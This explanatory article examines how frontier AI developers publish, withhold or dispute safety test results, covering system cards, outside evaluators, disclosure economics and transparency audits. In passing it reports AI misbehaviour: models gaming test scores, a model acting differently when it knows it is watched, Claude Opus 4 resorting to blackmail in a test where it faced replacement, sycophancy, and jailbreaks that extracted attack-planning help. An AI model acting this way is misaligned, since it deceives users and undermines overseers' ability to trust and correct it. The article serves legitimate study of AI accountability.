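# Transparency obligations for frontier AI developers when safety test results are unpublished or disputed

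## Safety tests, system cards and outside evaluators

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, though each law defines the category differently. Before they release a new model, these companies run safety evaluations, which test what harmful things the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. Third-party evaluators (government institutes, non-profits, companies and academic groups that test models they did not build) also run such tests. The public learns of the results mostly from the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. US state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish a related document, the transparency report, when they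 deploy a new frontier model.

Developers leave some safety test results unpublished and publish others with too little detail for anyone to check. Many specific findings that third-party evaluators report about an identified model or developer get no public response. Transparency obligations are legal or voluntary rules meant to close these gaps.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do, or help someone do, if nothing restricted it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In simpler capability tests, evaluators ask a model long sets of technical questions, or compare how well people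 do a task with the model and with an ordinary internet search.

A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to work on its own, including things nobody asked for. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives models tasks and counts how often they game the scoring instead of doing the work. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

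In a safeguards evaluation, testers try to get past the protections that a developer has put around a model. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by seeking help with planning an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards activated on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

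A model that gives no help with a weapon during a test may lack the capability, or its safeguards may have blocked the request, and the two are easy to confuse. If the safeguards blocked it, anyone who bypasses them could still get help from the model. For this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a "helpful only" version of each model, which does not refuse requests, as well as the version the public will use.

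No evaluation can show that a model is safe in every setting. Testers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but a failed attack shows only that they did not find one with the access and time they had. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. It is harder still when models can tell that they are being tested. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-6 Astra had begun to recognise when someone was watching it and changed its explanations accordingly. Evaluations are still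 among the best evidence anyone has about these systems, so it matters what happens to the results.

### How a result becomes a duty

A developer's own safety framework determines most of the consequences of a test. This written policy sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each result. The non-profit evaluator METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found the same basic structure in each. The developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability such as real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commits to test whether its models are approaching them. If they are, it must guard the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run elsewhere) more closely and add safeguards before release.

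*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, adds a second round of assessment for models that cross a threshold. In this round, the developer applies extra protections, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for more training or for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. The company now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each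 step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, and the rating required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold based on its own reading of the evidence it had gathered. A developer that controls the results can therefore control whether outsiders see that the duty applies. If it never releases a worrying score, or judges that the score falls just short of the threshold, outsiders cannot point to a crossing or a broken promise.

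The developer also writes the rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold. A rewrite can make a rule stricter, and the article's figure of about 20% computing overhead for OpenAI's new monitoring does not suggest leniency. But it also shows that a high test result brings a substantial computing burden. OpenAI reviews such judgements internally. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) names its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers.

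The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. If a framework doesn't quantify a threshold, people may disagree about whether a model crossed it even when the developer publishes every test score.

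Developers sometimes disclose bad news themselves. OpenAI announced the Critical finding, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But outsiders have to take such decisions on trust, including those that developers never disclose.

### Who tests, and with what access

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They know how they built the model and can test it throughout training, so their evaluations can go deeper than anyone else's. They also hire outside specialists, such as biologists or professional hackers, to design tests or provide extra staff during busy periods. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation and distinguishes it from work that checks the developer's claims. The specialists' evaluations are for internal use, so the public will normally hear about them only if the developer discloses them.

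Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise. METR studies how far models can work on their own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model hiding its real aims), and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Government institutes cover more ground and can draw on their governments' knowledge of threats. They include AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

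What these outsiders can find depends on what the developer lets them touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three levels:

- black-box access, where the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning;
- grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word;
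- white-box access, which opens the whole system, including the internal activity of the network and the ability to retrain the model.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, little technical information about the model, and days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier AISI timetable allows one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, including time for staff to check and write up the results, and several weeks for its deepest. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra but got four, so it cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

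Developers have real reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or expose how a safeguard works to people who want to break it. A model without refusals is dangerous to hand over, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues accept these concerns but think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and the security practices of other industries can probably address them.

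A newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, puts reviewers inside the company with access to non-public systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Embedded reviewers do not always get full access. That summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved.

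### From test run to system card

AISI's safeguards test of GPT-5.5 shows how many steps a result must go through before it reaches readers. Before any test starts, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on which version of the model to test, what to test it for, and for how long. Anything they leave out goes untested, and readers of the system card may never learn of the omission.

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI then said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. However, AISI could not properly test that final configuration. Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be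 robust, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this.

Developers keep changing a model and its safeguards up to release, so a finding that was correct for last week's version may already be out of date. A careful report would specify which version the evaluator tested and whether anyone repeated the test after any fix.

Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what reports on safety tests should include, and system cards often contain little about how the developer reached its numbers. A report can reduce a finding to one sentence, or leave out the conditions needed to interpret it, such as how many attempts the testers made or whether the safeguards were on. Some cuts are legitimate, such as redactions to protect security, trade secrets or public safety. GAO made similar cuts in its own report, withholding the prompts its investigators had used and the names of the chatbots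 behind each set of results.

Developers also sometimes publish safety reports only after people are already using the model. In May 2025 Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that developers had launched models without their reports, which sometimes followed months later and sometimes never came.

An evaluator can also publish its own findings if its agreement with the developer allows it. Under a non-interference commitment, the developer promises not to block, edit or delay the findings, apart from agreed redactions. The final step is the public response, in which the developer states what it did, or declined to do, about a specific outside finding.

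### Four failures

It pays to keep the ways of losing a result apart, because they need different remedies.

The first failure is that nobody ran the test. A duty to publish results does not address this. For example, AISI did not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and SecureBio dropped some of its testing when its week with Astra was shortened.

In the second case, someone ran the test but kept the result private. Outsiders usually cannot distinguish this from the first case. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel. Just four had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. The survey's count does not show how many of the other 26 had unpublished test results.

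The third failure is publishing a conclusion without enough detail for readers to check it. A system card might report that a model "did not cross the threshold" but leave out the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would have counted as crossing.

The fourth failure is that a developer contests or ignores an outside finding and gives no public answer. Disagreement is not itself a failure if readers can weigh both sides, as they can with the GAO test. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, while OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO conceded that a comparison with search would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope.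 It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, but stood by its finding that ChatGPT had given information useful in an attack.

Such exchanges seem to be rare. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of them, or 86%. The standard was strict, since the company had to document a particular fix and credit it to the finding. The 154 could therefore include flaws that developers fixed quietly, which the public cannot distinguish from flaws they left alone.

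## Why unpublished and unanswered results weaken accountability

Transparency and accountability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A developer could publish hundreds of pages about a model and never have to answer for any of them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A later work, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, treats these three steps as the usual way to break down the relationship.

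Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition fits companies well enough. The actor is the frontier developer, and the forum could be a regulator, a legislature, a court or even a journalist. Bovens wanted the forum to be specific, because publishing something to the world at large does not ensure that anyone will scrutinise it. He also wanted the actor to be obliged, formally or informally, to give an account. A system card that a developer publishes by choice, on its own schedule and in its own format, meets neither condition.

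The consequences can be fines, but Bovens also included bad publicity, and he noted that the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't force an agency to change, but they can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press for change. Third-party evaluators of AI models are in much the same position. They cannot stop a release, but their findings can give a regulator, a customer or a company's board a reason to act.

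### Where each failure breaks the relationship

If nobody runs a test, the developer has no result to report. A regulator could still ask why there was no test, but only if it knew about the gap. If the developer runs the test and chooses to keep the result private, accountability also fails at the first step, reporting. Outsiders then can't question the result or impose consequences, because they don't know it exists.

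A safety report can give outsiders some evidence but not enough to challenge the company's conclusion. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who looked at OpenAI's tests of whether its model o1-preview could help with biological weapons. OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for the real task. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

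When a developer gives no public answer to an outside finding, as with most of those in the Belfer Center's study, a customer or regulator who reads the finding doesn't know whether the flaw is fixed, trivial or still open. They therefore can't tell whether to do anything about it.

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". In Bovens's terms, the developer acts as its own forum. This can go wrong even when everyone is honest. For example, OpenAI's testing failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree with users), and Transformer suggested that outside experts might have caught it.

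### Why silence should give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that nobody needs to force sellers to disclose what they know. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller expects this, so the best policy is to state the true number, even when it is low.

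Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this "unravelling". The seller with the best news discloses it first, which makes the silent sellers look worse, so the seller with the next best news discloses too, and so on.

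If this worked for AI, readers would assume that a developer that left its biological weapons results out of a system card had the worst possible results. Any developer with better results would therefore want to publish them. The government would need a law against lying but not one requiring disclosure, a distinction Grossman drew.

The argument depends on some demanding conditions, including that people can check the claim. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can prove him wrong, because nobody knows what "best" means. A developer's statement that its model "did not cross the threshold" has the same problem if the developer never put a number on the threshold in its safety framework.

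Inferring bad results from silence also assumes that disclosure has no downside. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), when disclosure is costly, a seller with fairly good news may keep quiet because the news isn't good enough to cover the cost. A developer might likewise withhold fairly good test results to avoid revealing a trade secret or a hint about how to break a safeguard.

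Published results may all be accurate and still be unrepresentative. In one version of Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many observations, and the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can protect himself by assuming that the unreported observations are no better than the worst one he has seen. But he needs to know how many there are, and a system card that lists ten tests does not show whether the developer ran ten or forty.

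### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Milgrom acknowledged his biggest assumption, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so detect any concealment. He suggested that others could drop this assumption but did not do so himself.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firms' future earnings. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. As Dye's *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015) explains, a seller with bad news can stay silent and "pool" with sellers who have no news, because buyers cannot tell them apart and an honest seller with no news cannot credibly prove it. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*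 (1988) also found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 200 would do badly on a safety test and 800 would do well, so the prior chance of a bad result is 20%. Suppose also that developers publish 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones.

Suppose first that everyone knows that every developer ran the test. Developers keep quiet about 10% of the 800 good results, which is 80 models, and about 70% of the 200 bad ones, which is 140 models. The chance that a silent developer is hiding a bad result is:

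140 ÷ (140 + 80) = 140 ÷ 220 ≈ 64%

Now suppose that developers run the test on only half of the models, whatever the result would be, and outsiders don't know which half. The 500 untested models include 100 that would have done badly. Among the 500 tested models, developers keep quiet about 40 good results and 70 bad ones. Outsiders now see 610 models with no published result, and the chance that any one of them is bad is:

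(100 + 70) ÷ (500 + 40 + 70) = 170 ÷ 610 ≈ 28%

Silence tripled readers' suspicion in the first case and barely changed it in the second. About 82% of the silent developers have nothing to publish, which makes the rest hard to identify. A developer with a bad result can publish it and remove all doubt, or say nothing and leave readers' suspicion at 28%. Even a little uncertainty is enough to hide these developers. If developers tested 90% of the models instead of half, silence would still point to a bad result only 49% of the time.

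Outsiders could recover much of the lost information from a list of which models developers had tested, even if no more results were published. The list would divide the 610 models without published results into 500 untested models, each with a 20% chance of being bad, and 110 tested models, each with a 64% chance. Outsiders would then know which developers to ask about missing results and which to ask about missing tests.

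The example may understate how suspicious readers should be of silent developers, because it assumes that developers choose which models to test without any idea of how the models will perform. A developer that expects a bad result may skip the test for that reason, and readers' suspicion should then be higher than 28%. The example also fixes the publication rates, whereas developers in the economists' models decide what to publish by anticipating how readers will react.

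In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about safety testing, although it had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer noted that during those weeks it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing. Some people argued that the promise didn't require Google to publish the report at the same time as the model. Even if they were right, outsiders couldn't tell whether the report was late or the tests hadn't been done. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card.

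People may also be too trusting when they know that the information exists. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because withheld results are not usually published later.

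Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye studied sellers who must compensate buyers if someone later discovers that they withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, larger damages made sellers disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing, which gives sellers more reason to stay silent. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, since the buyer would get none of it. Still, a legislature should not assume that a heavier penalty will always increase disclosure.

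### Cotra's argument for open evidence

So far the case for publishing has been about catching developers that hide bad results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay about the risk of humans losing control of AI, makes a different case that would hold even if every developer were honest. Ajeya Cotra wrote the essay, dated 25 September, in a personal capacity, but she has a professional interest in the subject because she worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

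That summer's incidents had led to a lot of talk about outsiders "verifying" developers' safety claims and "auditing" their compliance. Cotra thought this was premature because auditors would have very little to check. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims about this are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all of the important questions.

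She argued that permanently reducing the risk will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and internationally. To write such standards, people first need to agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works. They can't agree on any of this if the only evidence is someone's opinion that things are fine, whether that opinion comes from a company or an outside evaluator. If an evaluator spends weeks inside a developer and publishes only a verdict, readers can't check the evaluator's judgement any more than they could check the company's.

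Cotra's remedy is for developers and evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could form their own view on the hard scientific questions. She expected three groups to benefit:

- Researchers at rival companies could copy a method and find out whether it works on their own models. They already read each other's system cards for this purpose, but the cards leave out too much practical detail.
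- Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion about standards. They stand to lose from a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company employees do from moving fast.
- Anyone choosing or relying on an evaluator could see whether it did a good job, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra said that people have tried to have companies share the evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons, and that outside scientists would still not see it. A regulator with full access and a duty of confidentiality would be a stronger alternative, and it could write standards without publishing the evidence. But the public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, and Cotra's point about checking the evaluators would apply to the regulator too.

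Cotra's argument is strongest for the risk she was writing about, because detailed evidence on how a company monitors its AI agents is mostly useful to people who want to do the same. The case for publishing everything is much weaker when the evidence shows in detail how a model helped with a pathogen, since people could also misuse it. In any case, Cotra did not ask for perfection. METR's Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code.

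### Does publishing punish the candid?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described one of the tests, in which Anthropic gave the model fictional emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that an engineer was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer on multiple occasions, although it started with less drastic efforts. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" because it left the model with no ethical options.

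Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* both explained in the text that the setting was artificial, but readers who saw only the headlines would have missed this. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, picked out another passage from the system card, which said that the model might lock users out of their systems or email the media and the police if they were doing something seriously wrong and its instructions told it to "take initiative".

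The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, claimed that OpenAI's o3 would resort to blackmail with far less provocation than Claude 4. He thought people were angry at Anthropic over warning signs that only Anthropic had looked for. He also shared David Manheim's comparison that if only one car company published how many people its cars killed, it "would look monstrously unsafe", regardless of how safe its rivals' cars were.

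The label also stuck. A year later, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) still introduced the subject as the time Claude threatened to reveal an affair. It gave only one sentence to Anthropic's finding of similar behaviour in other companies' models.

This is a serious objection. Under Grossman's model, readers would have assumed that the developers who published nothing had something worse to hide. Instead, many readers were alarmed by the one that had published. A developer's communications staff could reasonably conclude from that reaction that the next system card should be shorter.

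The objection has limits, since some of the bad publicity was deserved. Axios also reported that an outside group had found more scheming and deception in an early version of Opus 4 than in any other frontier model it had encountered, and had recommended against releasing that version. Public embarrassment over a finding like this is one of the informal consequences Bovens had in mind. Anthropic also got some credit, as Fortune contrasted its full safety report with the late or missing ones from Google and OpenAI. In Manheim's comparison, the company that publishes its deaths also has the clearest incentive to reduce them. Anthropic later investigated the blackmail and reported in May 2026 that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had done it in testing.

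The best reply is that candour is so damaging to a developer because it is optional. If every car company had to publish the number of deaths in its cars, none would stand out for doing so. The objection is therefore a reason to require disclosure from every developer rather than rely on volunteers. But that wouldn't fully resolve it. If the requirement covers only tests that developers choose to run, the developer that looks least hard for problems will have the cleanest record. Anthropic found the blackmail because it built an elaborate scenario to look for it, and a rule that rewarded companies for not building such scenarios would make things worse.

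### Gamed tests and missing standards

A published test may also soon stop being a useful measure of safety, because a developer can train its next model on the tasks, or the tasks can end up in the training data by accident. The model can then pass without being any safer. Anthropic's report that the blackmail has stopped raises this question. According to Thubron, the company achieved this by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and found that teaching principles worked better than demonstrations alone. That seems broader than training for the test, but outsiders can't rule out that the models learned to behave well mainly in scenarios of this kind.

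Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, however, because a developer that writes its own tests can still train against them. Cotra made this complaint about the alignment benchmarks that companies report now, where it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. Outsiders who know how a developer trained and tested a model at least have a chance of noticing. The objection is still a good reason to keep some test questions private and replace them regularly, but not to hide the scores or the fact that a test took place.

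The last objection is that results can mislead when there are no standards for producing them. Thubron, for example, reports that Claude models resorted to blackmail "up to 96%" of the time when something threatened their goals or existence. That figure is the highest rate from tests of several versions, in scenarios that Anthropic designed to provoke bad behaviour. A reader could mistake it for the chance that Claude will blackmail a user, or compare it with a rival's rate of, say, 5% on a much gentler test. On this view, developers should wait to publish until everyone measures the same thing in the same way.

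But somebody has to work out what to measure, and Cotra argues that they need the evidence to do it. If publication has to wait for standards that themselves depend on published results, neither will ever arrive. Until there are standards, published results could still mislead people, mostly readers who compare numbers across companies. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the conditions of each test along with the score. Until the tests are comparable, regulators should be slow to rank companies by their scores or to attach automatic penalties to those scores.

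## Finding out which tests were run and which were published

A reader can check most new models using the developer's safety framework, the system card, and the date when people could first use the model. The framework comes first because it is the closest thing to a public list of the tests the developer has committed to running. Developers rewrite these policies, so the reader needs the version in force on release day, from a web archive if necessary. The reader copies from it every risk the developer promised to test for, along with any promises about outside testers or timing.

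The reader then looks for each promised test in the system card, which may give a result, mention the test without a result, or leave the test out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a test mentioned without a result. Amazon wrote that people inside and outside the company and automated tools had attacked its Nova models to look for weaknesses, but it did not publish what they found.

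The reader next records the dates. The release date should be the first day the public could use the model, even if the developer called the release a preview or an experiment. If the system card came out later, the reader notes how many days later.

The last step is to record what is missing and whether its absence has been confirmed. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Even careful searchers miss things, so it is only fair to ask the developer about a gap before announcing it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched for six companies' disclosures on 100 topics and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 topics per company and missed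 something on eight. Companies' replies to their draft scores raised the final scores in that index by almost ten points on average.

### What the systematic checks found

Several groups have checked many companies in this way. Wan and colleagues work on an annual index of companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. Staufer and colleagues' paper is the full version of the AI agent survey that the University of Cambridge described. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House, and the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade developers on safety.

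| Study | What it covered | Evidence | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | Up to 31 December 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 yes-or-no indicators | Flagship models as of May 2025 | Average 41 out of 100, from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 AI agents, 45 fields of information each | Up to 31 December 2025 | No public information in 135 of 240 safety fields |
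| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, 37 indicators, seven expert reviewers | Up to 3 June 2026 | From F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) |

The overall scores cover much more than safety tests, so the individual indicators are more useful here. All 16 companies in the White House study had reported what their models could do, but only five had reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five companies had published the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had done both.

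Wan and colleagues found a similar gap. Twelve of the 13 companies they studied published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation. Companies probably publish more about capabilities because good scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue them.

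Disclosure is worse for agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 and found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party tests of only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Some companies disclose little more than that a test took place. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had outsiders try to break into its Breeze product but published neither their methods nor their results.

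In the most recent of these checks, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F.

In the White House study, Google, Meta and Amazon got credit for reporting safety evaluations, but they were not among the four companies Wan and colleagues listed. The studies covered different models, and Wan and colleagues counted only companies that published the results when they released the model. Such a deadline can change how open a company looks.

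### What the scores leave out

All four studies rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor safety practices from one that simply doesn't publish its practices. Its survey of the companies helps a little, but only five of the nine answered, and this was the first time xAI didn't.

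Each study also has its own limits. Wan and colleagues scored one flagship model per company. OpenAI's was o3, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that hosts the index, so GPT-4.1's missing system card did not affect OpenAI's score. The total score is also a poor guide to safety reporting, because only ten of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks and the measures taken against them. Many of the others are about training data, computing power or how people use the model.

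The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall probably reflects harder questions, because the team rewrote them between those years and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, so an agent built on a Claude model could have blank safety fields even though Anthropic had published a long system card for the model. This rule makes sense because an agent's tools, memory and permissions can make it dangerous in ways that tests of the model alone would not reveal. Still, the count of 25 does not mean that those products were entirely untested. The survey also leaves out agents that companies use only internally.

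The White House study's scores depend heavily on interpretation. Wang and colleagues report that the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the promises were so vague. Scorers disagreed on only about a tenth of the scores in Wan and colleagues' index. Companies could also get some points without doing anything, as when Anthropic got full marks for watermarking audio and images because it didn't make models that produce either. And apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies never agreed to publish proof that they were keeping their promises, so a company that scored zero on a promise may have kept it privately.

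The Future of Life Institute's grades are hard to trace. Reviewers could weight the indicators however they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody can work out how much a missing test lowered a company's grade. The "information sharing" grade also depends partly on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could publish every test it ran and still lose marks for not endorsing that call.

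### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and opened it to free users within days. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to get feedback before a full launch. She said the company had already done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, while the model was still labelled experimental.

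For those 22 days, outsiders had only Google's word that it had done the tests. Doshi's argument also relied heavily on the model's experimental label. The label was a warning to expect flaws, but it did not reduce the number of people who could ask the model for dangerous help.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. In August 2025, 60 of them signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

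OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and never gave it a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card. He said it therefore raised different safety questions from a frontier model. OpenAI also published GPT-4.1's scores on some standard safety tests on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub.

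This is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities. If o3 is the stronger model and its tests found no unacceptable risk, a weaker model is unlikely to help somebody build a weapon. The argument is less convincing for safeguards and behaviour, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak or more likely to mislead its users. OpenAI could have addressed this gap by publishing a short system card that listed which of o3's results it was relying on and which tests it had repeated.

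Other companies left gaps that year too. Stanford HAI points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship.

### What the companies had promised

Google and OpenAI were among the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised that their reports on new models would include the safety evaluations conducted, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. This did not require a system card as plainly as critics of the two releases thought, mainly because the text is unclear about which models it covers.

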